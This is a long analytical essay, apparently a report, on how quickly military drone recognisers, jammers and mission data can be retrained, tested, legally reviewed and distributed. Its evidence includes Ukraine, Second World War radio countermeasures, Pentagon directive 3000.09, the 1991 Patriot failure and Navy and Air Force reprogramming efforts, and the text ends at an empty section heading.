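*Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russian forces started to trouble Ukraine with fibre-optic drones in mid-2024. Shutyi puts the turning point at the end of that year. The institute estimates that the drones could reach about seven kilometres behind the front in early spring 2025 and about 20 by summer. Shutyi gives ten kilometres for that spring, up from three a few months earlier. The two sources may be describing different parts of the front, but both report a steep rise within half a year. Armies had already been steering missiles by wire for decades.

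Ukraine responded with physical defences, and by July 2025 workers were hanging nets over supply roads to catch the drones. Ukrainian brigades also developed cheap interceptor drones, as the retired Australian general Mick Ryan describes in an article for the Lowy Institute. Russian crews then flew their drones higher, repainted them to make them harder to see and found ways to detect and dodge the interceptors. Ryan says this happened "very quickly" but gives no dates. Ukraine also adopted fibre-optic drones. By September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones that its National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

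About a year passed between the first Russian fibre-optic drones and the nets over the highways. A jammer that taught itself new signals would not have shortened that year, because the drones had no radio signal for it to learn. The cable also weakens the case for on-board learning on the attacker's side. If the imaginary drone with the netting problem flew on a fibre, its pilot would keep the picture and the controls however often the enemy changed the jamming. The fibre can snag on trees and limits the drone's range, so it doesn't suit every mission. On missions it does suit, it removes the fastest-changing threat that advocates of on-board learning can cite. It also gives people a link for collecting new pictures from the drone and later sending back a retrained recogniser.

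### Camouflage and decoys

Evidence about changes of appearance is scarce and contains almost no numbers. In autumn 2023, after a series of Ukrainian drone attacks, observers first saw car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes the chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that tyres on a plane's wings make "a lot of computer vision models" struggle to recognise it. The officer did not say which models or how often they failed.

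Russian military trucks appeared with zebra stripes in 2026. Todd Humphreys explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that striped trucks are unlikely to be in a recogniser's training data, so the software may fail to recognise them. The explanation is plausible, given how badly netting affected the TNO detector, but the laboratory does not report that stripes have saved any trucks. Human pilots still fly battlefield drones remotely and would have little trouble recognising a striped truck.

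Crews have also welded cages and metal sheets to their tanks, mainly to make drones explode before they reach the hull. These additions also change the vehicle's outline. Decoys cause the opposite error by making the software detect a vehicle where there is none. There are no public figures from the war on how much cages, netting, stripes or decoys reduce the accuracy of recognition software in service, or on how long a new pattern works before developers retrain the software.

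New Russian camouflage and decoys appeared in mid-2022, and volunteers reportedly responded with a retrained model within days. That makes three dated changes in four years, each in a different kind of target, which is not enough to establish how often countermeasures change. The real interval could be much shorter, because neither side has any reason to announce which camouflage works. It could also be longer than for radio, because a pilot or programmer can change a frequency from a keyboard, while somebody has to repaint each truck or hang a net over it. Premise 1 therefore remains unproven for target recognisers.

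### Is this pace new?

Brull (2026), in *The drone war is becoming a race to adapt, rather than perfect*, argues that victory now depends on innovating fast. Brull runs a company that makes radar-absorbing fibres, and the article promotes new forms of chaff, clouds of metal-coated fibres that confuse radar. Brull notes that aircraft and ships have used chaff since the Second World War. In that war, measures and countermeasures followed each other about as fast as in many of the exchanges in Ukraine.

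In June 1940 British scientists discovered that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets at night, using a system called Knickebein. The British first jammed the beams with whatever transmitters they could adapt, including hospital equipment, and had purpose-built jammers working by September. By then a specialist German unit was already using a more precise system, X-Gerät, on other frequencies. When the Luftwaffe bombed Coventry on 14 November, the British jammers used against X-Gerät were transmitting the wrong tone. Engineers found the right tone by examining a receiver from a bomber that had come down on the English coast. In early 1941 the British were jamming a third system, Y-Gerät. The Germans used three systems in well under a year, and the British answered each within a few months, mostly with new hardware.

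Chaff produced a slower exchange of countermeasures. British bombers first dropped it, under the code name Window, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and lost only 12 of 791 aircraft. The British had held it back for more than a year because they feared the Germans would copy it. Within weeks, German commanders were sending some fighters to hunt by eye over the burning target and using ground controllers to guide others towards the bomber stream. A new airborne radar, SN-2, which existing Window did not affect, reached German night fighters in large numbers that winter. The British learned how to jam it only after a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake in July 1944.

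Historians of these famous cases tend to record the changes that mattered and leave out the small adjustments that fill accounts of Ukraine. Allowing for that, new tactics took weeks and new equipment took months in the 1940s, much as they do now. The clearest difference today is software. Ukrainian programmers could put MILELRS on receivers that soldiers already owned, whereas the night fighters of 1943 needed a new radar. Software is therefore the part of the contest that has sped up most since then, and it is also where people can send out a fix fastest.

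### Has any weapon adapted by itself?

People made the changes in every Ukrainian case above where the source identifies who made them. Programmers wrote the firmware, manufacturers altered the guidance systems, and crews hung nets or flew around jammers. None of the sources documents a weapon that learned a countermeasure during operations and then acted on what it had learned.

Several devices come close enough to adapting on their own to cause confusion. The Ukrainian firm Rise Technologies has introduced Nakande, a 160-gram drone radio that hops between frequencies to keep its link (Mukhina, 2026, *160 grams, 118-km link, and jam-resistance by frequency-hopping*). Other radios scan for an unjammed channel and move to it. MILELRS can switch channels automatically. An anti-jam antenna may recalculate many times a second how to combine the signals from its elements. All of these react faster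 than a person could. But they are similar to the stored library, because engineers chose the channels and wrote the rules beforehand and can test both before the drone takes off.

Autonomous drones are another source of confusion, because a drone can be autonomous without learning. On 2 December 2026 Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming over Kyiv was forcing Russian drones to choose targets with their on-board systems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* adds that the city's jamming stops drones that rely on radio or satellite navigation, but not autonomous ones. Russian engineers seem to have answered jamming by removing the need for a link, but neither report contains evidence that the drones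 alter their own software in flight. The same goes for the Russian Chernika-2, which the Institute for the Study of War describes as navigating by comparing the ground with images that its crew loaded in advance.

There could be an exception that has been kept secret. Engineers who recover a wrecked drone may find a trained model in its memory without being able to tell whether the drone changed it after launch. Even so, advocates of on-board learning can't yet cite Ukraine as proof that it works in combat. The war does show that people have often managed to counter fast-changing radio threats, though they lost drones and lives while they worked out how. Schwennesen and colleagues found that Ukrainian operators and technicians had some help from AI, asking language tools how to solve configuration problems in the field and then making the changes to the drones themselves.

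## Why does a tested update take so long?

A tested update takes a long time mainly because people must find out that the software is failing, collect examples of the failure, test a correction and get permission to release it. The retraining itself usually takes hours. Premise 2, that the enemy has often changed again before the fix arrives, is therefore true of some weapons, but machine learning seldom causes the delay. In two well-documented cases, fixes to the F-35 fighter's mission data waited for test equipment, and a fix for a Patriot battery in 1991 waited for transport.

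Getting a corrected recogniser onto the imaginary drone takes eight stages: noticing the failure, collecting data, labelling it, retraining, regression testing, safety and legal review, distribution, and loading. The first five are largely technical, although budgets and secrecy rules also affect them. Review is institutional, since its length depends on who has to sign and how many other requests are waiting. Distribution and loading depend partly on data links and partly on who has authority to use them.

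### From the first failure to a retrained model

Failures can be hard to notice because weapons miss for many reasons, a problem Ukrainian assessors had with Excalibur. Suppose the drone's attacks normally succeed 60 percent of the time, and the new netting cuts that to 40. A standard statistical test needs nearly 50 observed attacks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. A unit that makes ten attacks a day reaches that number within a week, while a unit that makes two a week needs about half a year. An operator who watches the drone fail to mark a netted tank on the screen learns of the problem much sooner.

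Sometimes the first clue is a mismatch between the software and other intelligence. Colonel Craig Andrle's wing sent F-35s to Germany in early 2022 to patrol NATO's eastern border. Andrle later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft had detected a Russian-made SA-20 air-defence system but did not identify it. Intelligence officers already knew what it was, and Andrle thought its crew might be using a wartime mode the Americans had never seen. Without the other intelligence, the pilots would have had no particular reason to blame their mission data for the unidentified signal.

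Next, the developers need pictures of the netting. A reconnaissance drone can bring them back, but a one-way attack drone destroys its recordings when it hits, so it has to transmit the pictures before then, which jamming makes difficult. The pictures may also be secret, in which case a contractor's engineers cannot use them until someone clears both the pictures and the engineers. On a quiet front with a good link, getting clearance could easily take longer than collecting the pictures.

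Labelling is slow but predictable. If an analyst takes half a minute to draw a box around a vehicle and name its type, 1,000 vehicles take a little over eight hours, and several analysts can share the work. Netting makes vehicles harder to label because it hides the features that distinguish one tank from another, and analysts must tell a Leopard 2 from a T-90 under the same cover that caused the recogniser to fail.

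After that, one modern graphics processor can retrain a small recogniser on a few thousand pictures in hours. New coding tools will not save much time here. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the Pentagon's Accelerated Mission Software guidance covers AI-assisted programming. AI can help programmers write and repair code, but a retrained recogniser needs new examples and a test, and may need no new code.

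### Testing the new version

Regression testing takes longer than retraining because ruling out rare errors takes many trials. If a recogniser makes a certain error with probability p, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 percent confident that the new version mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military vehicle, testers must show it about 3,000 pictures of civilian trucks and see no such mistake.

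The number of trials a test needs depends on the error rate the testers want to rule out. A small update needs as many trials as a large one, unless the testers can show that their results for the old version still apply. Civilian trucks look the same as before, so with a good library of recorded pictures the whole test may take minutes. But 3,000 frames of the same dozen trucks from one flight are worth far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Pictures of the new camouflage netting are even scarcer, so testers can quickly check whether the update has made the system worse at what it could already do, but may have to wait for enough evidence that it works on the new camouflage.

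Flight tests are slower than laboratory tests because every trial needs an aircraft and a range. They can also be less informative, as with the mission data files that F-35s rely on to identify radars. The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida builds and tests these files for American F-35s. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees realistic trials of new weapons, warned in its report for 2014 against cutting the laboratory work short to have a set of files ready for the Marine Corps by July 2015. It said open-air test ranges could verify only a small portion of the data.

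The test office complained in several annual reports that the laboratory had too few signal generators to imitate the dense mix of radars an F-35 would meet in a major war, and that the programme was slow to buy more. The fleet also flies with several generations of hardware and software, so engineers must produce and test different files for different aircraft. A better training algorithm would not have eased either problem.

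Upgrades to the aircraft have added to the work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in September 2025 that all 110 F-35s Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. Much of the delay came from Technology Refresh 3, a new set of processors and software. In its fiscal 2024 report, the test office put dedicated operational testing of the upgraded aircraft in mid to late fiscal 2026, about two years after units began to receive them.

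These long delays are for new aircraft systems and complete sets of files, not for responding to one new radar signal. Engineers can change a few entries in an existing file much faster, and the Air Force's target for an emergency change is 24 hours. The F-35 delays therefore support premise 2 for large changes but don't settle it for small ones, which are probably closer to what an enemy's new jammer would require.

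### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Once a new version has passed its engineers' tests, officials must decide whether to allow it into service. For American weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, the main rules are in DoDD 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, any change made after initial operational testing, a weapon's first full trial by military users in realistic conditions, must go through "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not got worse. Testers should use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible.

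The amount of further testing depends on what the update changes. If it creates a new operating state, or condition the system can be in, the test office can order additional tests "tailored" to that state. If it alters how the system moves from one state to another, the office may require new operational testing of the whole weapon. Retraining a recogniser on netting, with the same list of vehicle types, probably does neither, but an update that let the drone start searching for targets whenever it lost its link might well do both.

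The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, officials must verify that people can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive evidently treats retraining as a normal part of a weapon's life, but it does not define "rapidly", so programme managers could argue that a month is rapid compared with the year it used to take.

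Enemy action can create a need for tests even when the software hasn't changed. The armed services must monitor changes in the operational environment and decide when these call for more testing. Under this rule, the new netting is a reason to re-examine the frozen recogniser as well as any replacement.

Some updates also need senior review, though many do not. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Three senior officials must then approve the modified weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding. Neither decision has a time limit. If the original approval covered vehicles under many kinds of camouflage, a new pattern of netting should not require another review, but a narrowly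 written approval would cause a delay with each new pattern.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need senior review. Just Security notes that some drones capable of more independence fall into this category in practice. Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, its operator must still decide whether to attack each target. Updates to a drone used that way would need testing and legal review but not review by the Pentagon's most senior officials, so complaints about slow senior review don't apply to them.

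The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and its accompanying requirements in cases of urgent military need. The waiver removes the need for the six signatures, but it doesn't cover the separate sections on testing changes and on legal review of modifications, so it gives no authority to send out an untested version.

### Does the directive forbid learning?

According to Lawfare, the directive sets out when a system needs extra scrutiny without prohibiting or permitting any specific type, but many people inside and outside the Defense Department have believed that it bans certain weapons. The confusion may also have caused delays. One source told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version it had not been clear whom to approach or how to start a review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, described the 2023 changes as "relatively minor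 clarifications and refinements", issued because the department must renew, change or cancel its directives every ten years.

Under the directive, developers may retrain a model as often as they like if they test each version, and they must show that they can do it quickly. Captain Nunes's complaint that the directive cancels the benefits of machine learning is therefore wrong about supervised updates.

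On-board learning is much harder to reconcile with the rules. The directive does not mention machine learning, but the Congressional Research Service reads it as requiring new tests after a weapon has learned. A programme could argue that testing the learning procedure thoroughly beforehand was "appropriate" testing for every version the procedure might produce. The test office would have to judge that argument without any standard in the directive. In practice, the rules allow learning between tests but leave very little room for it after the last one.

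### The rewrite and the Senate's bill

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, ordered a rewrite of the directive. It gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September 2026, and ordered a review every year after that. In mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the January 2023 text. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version is the last confirmed text.

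The memorandum could support either looser or tighter rules. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but also to test and verify their systems rigorously. One of its four principles is headed "Adaptation", but it concerns tailoring commercial and open-source AI to government work, not weapons that learn in battle.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore could not send a new version straight to a weapon on its own authority, however fast its engineers worked. The clause also raises an awkward question about on-board learning, because if a drone retrains itself on whatever it sees, an enemy who arranges the scene can influence the model without the government knowing.

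A new definition of "weapon system" could also increase the number of updates that need review. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The argument is a good one, since a fault in shared targeting software could affect many weapons at once. But if the Pentagon adopted the idea without simplifying its procedures, updates to command software could end up waiting for review alongside updates to drones.

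Congress may put some of the existing rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write the directive's review process into statute and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, which would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft also includes language from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in charge of lethal force.

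The record-keeping rule would be fairly easy to meet with supervised updates, because engineers can archive each version and note when units began to use it. A weapon that learned on board would have to store each version of its model, or enough information to reconstruct it, and those records would have to survive the mission. The committee also proposed a central store of reports on failures and near misses, which could help with the first stage of an update. If three units each see the drone miss a netted tank once, they may not recognise a pattern, but an analyst who reads all three reports might.

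The committee's draft is not law, and it is unclear what happened to it later. Its provisions can become law only if they are in the final text that both chambers pass, and negotiators can drop or rewrite them before then. If they did become law, the Pentagon could no longer remove the review process simply by rewriting its own directive.

The same draft would give more work to a shrinking test office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds. The office does sometimes cause delay, as supporters of the cuts argue, because its staff can demand another trial. But if the law still requires the tests and fewer people plan and judge them, updates will wait longer or be tested less thoroughly. Fewer testers would not have helped the F-35 laboratory,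 which had too little test capacity.

The Pentagon has started to shorten some other approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo intended to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that can bring down drones. The memo is more about buying equipment than updating software, but for a unit that has to wait months for a new jammer, the effect may be the same.

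### When does retraining make a new weapon?

Lawyers also have to ask whether an updated weapon is still the one they approved. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States is not a party, but its policy requires legal review of all new or modified weapons. Reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category.

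The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* applies these rules to a problem much like the netting one. It is by Colonel Andrew McKee, a lawyer with the US Army's command for Europe and Africa, and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point. They describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and friendly sensors no longer recognise them. They think forces may need to send out an update within hours.

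Under Army rules, a fielded weapon loses its legal approval if soldiers substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects. The Army's National Security Law Division then has to review it again. McKee and Colclough say this central office cannot keep pace with tactical innovation. They may be right, but they do not say how long a typical review takes or describe a case in which soldiers lost an engagement while waiting for one. Their article is therefore stronger evidence that military lawyers expect a bottleneck than that legal review has already caused one.

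Much depends on the word "substantially". Retraining the drone to recognise the same tanks under tyres or netting does not change its intended use, and if the tests show no increase in errors, its anticipated effects should be much the same. Adding pickup trucks to its list of targets is different, because civilians drive pickups too. A harder case is a retrained recogniser that finds more netted tanks but also marks more farm machinery under tarpaulins. Its intended use is unchanged, but civilians face a greater risk. A lawyer would need the error rates from the regression test to decide that case, so poor testing would slow the legal work as well.

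McKee and Colclough do not settle when retraining requires a new review, and they ask the Army to define this. They offer three ways to reduce the delay. Lawyers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews, with a higher authority giving final approval later. Headquarters could set up a fast-track board, perhaps with AI to help sort the requests. Or the central office could review a basic system once and let theatre-level commanders and lawyers, who are responsible for a whole region of operations, review later modifications.

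Theatre-level review looks the most useful for camouflage and jamming, because the people deciding would know the local enemy and civilian traffic. But lawyers who work for a commander under attack may feel pressure to call a change minor, and two theatres might reach different decisions about the same update. A clear definition of a substantial change would limit both problems. Theatre-level review would still be a supervised process, with a person examining a particular version before anyone used it.

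A lawyer cannot do the same for a weapon that learns on board, because the version it will use tomorrow does not exist yet. The review would have to cover the learning procedure and the limits on what it may change. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The recommendation is not binding, but it identifies what a reviewer would need to know, and this would be very difficult to establish for a drone that can change how it identifies tanks.

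### Getting the fix to the weapon

The clearest record of slow distribution comes from the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery meant to protect the area did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) traced the failure to a timing error.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and its program multiplied the count by one tenth to get the time in seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits. This lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. By GAO's figures, the radar was searching 687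 metres from the right place, so the battery did not track the missile.

The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the system lost accuracy after only eight hours of continuous running. American crews had not collected such data, because their commanders feared the recording equipment might shut the system down. Programmers released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users about very long running times but did not say how many hours counted as very long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

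The repair was ready five days after the Israeli data arrived, but took ten more to reach the battery. Army officials attributed the second delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. A more precise warning could have arrived sooner, and crews could have acted on it at once, since restarting the computer took about a minute and reset the clock. Even a corrected Patriot might not have stopped this Scud. In a later report, GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of the war's Patriot engagements.

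Dhahran shows the harm that slow distribution can do, but it provides no evidence that enemies change faster than people can respond. Iraq had done nothing to cause the error and changed nothing while the repair was on its way. On-board learning would not have helped, because the fault was in the program's arithmetic, which new training data would not have corrected.

A secure network can now carry a patch to a connected base in minutes. Loading it can still take time when the drones are in crates at a dozen positions, some with no network link. Somebody has to connect each drone, install the new recogniser and confirm that it runs. Until every drone is updated, the unit also has to track which ones can recognise a tank under the new netting.

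## How fast can supervised updates become?

The US Navy has cut the time needed to get a new mine recogniser onto an underwater drone from six months to about a week. US Air Force programmers have changed the data in a jamming pod overnight and checked the change in flight the next day. Both delays are much shorter than the six to 12 weeks in which, by Bronk and Watling's estimate, a drone force needs new software, sensors or radios. Premise 2, that tested updates arrive after the enemy has changed again, is therefore weaker than the F-35's history suggests, provided people still test the updates before sending them out. Officials and companies have published much more about how fast updates are than about how they are tested.

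### Retraining mine recognisers

Sailors used to search underwater drone footage for mines, sorting explosives from fish traps. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a trained recogniser now does most of that work, and that sailors review its images before they declare an area clear. The recogniser has the same weakness as the one on the imaginary drone. According to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, the Navy's existing recognisers suit uniform seabeds with little marine life and do worse in cluttered coastal water. An enemy can also lay a type of mine missing from the training data.

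The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, started Project AMMO in 2022 to retrain these recognisers faster. Much of the old delay came from outside the training process. Domino Data Lab, one of the contractors, explains in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that the Navy had tied software updates to hardware maintenance, so a better recogniser had to wait for work on the drone itself. Crews can now send a new recogniser to a drone when it surfaces, without taking the drone out of the water.

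The published times differ. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, told Bloomberg that deploying a model used to take six months and now takes less than a week. Domino Data Lab says that deployment takes six days and that retraining has fallen from 12 months to six days, but a separate Domino case study gives two weeks for each. If deployment follows retraining, the whole process takes between 12 days and four weeks, down from a year and a half. The retraining figures come from the company selling the service, but Ksiazek has confirmed the fall in deployment time, and even four weeks would be a very large improvement.

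The Navy has kept funding the work. The first five contractors shared contracts worth at most $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes a second award that extended the work beyond mines, and in April 2026 the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. In ARY News' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, a Reuters story, the company's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, claimed that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of the year it would once have taken. Robinson was describing what the Navy could do, not an update it had made.

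None of these accounts describes the test a retrained model must pass. The software lets the Navy monitor each model's performance in the field, identify failures and send out corrections, but only after release. The sailors' review offers some protection, since a person can dismiss a fish trap that the recogniser has marked as a mine. It offers less protection against missed mines, the more dangerous error, because sailors won't see them if they look only at the images the recogniser has picked out.

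AMMO is still the best evidence that people can retrain and deliver an image recogniser within days or weeks, because it involves the same sort of software as the netting example. Its conditions are easier, though, because the Navy can recover an underwater drone's recordings when it surfaces, while a one-way attack drone destroys its own. Mines also stay where they are, and whoever laid them cannot easily disguise them again once the Navy has learned to recognise them.

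### Reprogramming jammers and warning receivers

Electronic warfare units have worked on the same problem for longer. In 2021 the US Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing at Eglin, partly to speed up the reprogramming of radars, jammers and warning receivers. The Air Force had been updating its F-15s and B-52s every quarter. In September 2023 the wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, set a goal of spotting a change in enemy signals, writing a fix and sending it out within three hours.

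Nine months later, after an internal exercise called Rapid Raven, Koslov reported that more than half of the wing's 70-odd systems were "near or underneath" that deadline, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*. Breaking Defense took the same remarks to mean that the wing could update at least 35 systems within three hours, but "near" could include systems that take longer. Koslov credited most of the gain to better procedures rather than new technology. Nobody outside the wing has published a check of the times, and Koslov conceded that they vary by system. Decades-old electronics with custom software are probably the slowest to update.

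Updates to the F-35's mission data files have sped up more modestly. Colonel Larry Fenner, Koslov's successor, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* that the military used to redo such files once or twice a year. By late 2024, one of the wing's squadrons had helped halve the time needed to produce them for the Marine Corps' F-35s, although Fenner would not give the current figure. Engineers in the United States still received an aircraft's recordings only after it landed. Fenner wanted software that would pick out unfamiliar signals in flight and send them before landing, but he hadn't found any worth having, and as a wing commander he could only recommend a purchase.

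The wing also designs the signals that American jammers transmit. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that the wing has halved the time this design work takes in some cases, and outlines the testing that remains. Engineers study the enemy system that matters most to commanders, design a signal against it and measure how badly the signal disrupts it. If the effect passes a secret threshold, they go on to a simulation or a test range. In March 2026 the wing's staff were still checking mission data files before release, according to Weichel's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing*. So the wing still runs tests on the faster schedule, but an outsider can't tell how thorough they are.

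The record is fuller for Angry Kitten, a jamming pod that began as a training aid for imitating enemy jammers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test* describes a two-week trial of 30 sorties in April 2022. Programmers wrote the pod's mission data before the trial, and a laboratory in Georgia checked it. Pilots then flew against simulated threats, programmers changed the data overnight based on those flights, and the next day's flights showed whether the changes had worked.

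The complete supervised update took about a day, including a final flight test. But the overnight work adjusted jamming techniques that several organisations had already evaluated for many months, and the programmers knew the signals they had to defeat. Programmers facing a new enemy radar may have neither advantage.

Later trials shortened the cycle again. Trevithick (2026), in *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates*, reports that a satellite link on the HC-130J, a rescue aircraft, allows updates between sorties instead of over several days. In some tests, engineers have flown aboard and altered the jamming in mid-flight, using reports from controllers on the ground. This is close to the speed that advocates want from on-board learning, but a person still decides on each change. In-flight changes require an aircraft large enough to carry engineers,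 however, and the engineers would not have the test-range controllers' reports on whether the jamming worked when facing an enemy.

F-16s carried the pod in combat against Iran in 2026. So far, only the HC-130J appears to have the satellite link, and there is no public figure for how quickly the pods were updated in combat.

The US Army wants soldiers to do some of this work themselves. Breaking Defense's *‘All about time’* (2025) describes a prototype that would let a soldier name the enemy system to be jammed, in speech or text, and receive code for a suitable signal. Its developers hope to cut the time this takes from weeks and months to hours and days. In July 2025 part of the tool still lacked permission to run on military networks, which often takes several months to get. The soldier would decide whether to load the new code, but might be able to test it only by switching it on.

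### Ukraine's makers and their data

Ukrainian firms update drones quickly because their builders and pilots are in constant touch. The update times these firms quote rarely separate changes to trained models from changes to antennas and firmware, and nobody has published test results for the volunteers' camouflage patch of 2022. Foreign companies have also moved staff closer to the users. The American software firm Palantir has a small team in Kyiv that adapts its products to front-line needs, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

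Ukraine has gone further than other countries in sharing the data that retraining requires. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes Avengers AI Labs, a government platform with more than five million labelled frames from the battlefield, along with sensor data covering millions of detections of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other objects. Most of the data comes from DELTA, the system in which Ukrainian forces combine battlefield reports and video.

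Labels make such a collection valuable. One analyst working 2,000 hours a year would need about 21 years to label five million frames at half a minute each. Software can probably do part of the labelling, so the library may save less time than this. A developer who starts with it can concentrate on the few hundred pictures of whatever is new.

In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign country to get access to the platform. Its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for equipment that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. The companies train their models inside a secure environment and cannot download the data. Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

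The length of that hold is not public, and it matters a lot for camouflage. If Russian crews start using a new netting and Ukraine releases its data a month later, a British firm will spend that month training on the old netting. Ukrainian developers may see pictures sooner. Neither government has published how long it takes to turn a new picture into a retrained model on a drone, so Avengers is evidence that a state can organise the data for fast updates, but not yet that the updates reach drones quickly.

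### Testing a new version in less time

Engineers can make testing faster without making it easier to pass. One way is to build an automated regression suite. Whenever a recogniser fails in a new way, engineers add the images and the correct answers to a permanent collection, and a computer tests every later version on the whole collection. Testing the tenth update then takes hardly more effort than testing the first.

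The test suite becomes less trustworthy with use. Suppose a team trains 20 new versions, none better than the old one, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing anyway. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A team in a hurry can easily fool itself by trying versions until one passes. It needs to save some images for the final candidate and replace them regularly.

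Simulation can supply conditions that are rare or dangerous to record. The TNO researchers used an image editor to add netting to training photographs, and testers could make test images the same way. They should not rely on the same editor for both, because a recogniser might learn to spot the editor's version of netting and pass the test without being able to recognise the real thing. Testing on even a few real photographs helps to catch this. Angry Kitten's testers checked files in a laboratory first and saved flights for what could only be tested in the air.

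Another method is to release an update in stages, giving it to a few units first and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Suppose ten drones out of 200 receive a new recogniser and each flies three times. A fault that appears on one flight in ten has a 96 percent chance of turning up in those 30 flights, but one that appears on one flight in 100 has only a 26 percent chance. Staged release is likely to catch frequent faults but will often miss rare ones. The first units also take a risk on behalf of the rest, which keep fighting with the old version in the meantime.

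On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to all its customers' Windows computers at once, crashing about 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. A bug in an automatic checker had let the file through. The company had been more careful with new versions of its program than with data files like this one. Armed forces could make the same mistake with mission data, which look less risky than new software. In an emergency, the US Air Force sends out mission data before it has finished checking them.

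CrowdStrike tried to roll back, or return to the previous version, by withdrawing the file. To roll back a drone's model, a unit must have kept the old one, know which drones carry the new one and be able to reload them. Rollback can't help drones already in the air without a link. It also restores the recogniser that the unit replaced because it was failing against the new netting. Still, the unit knows how the old version fails and can plan around it.

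### What the Pentagon now requires

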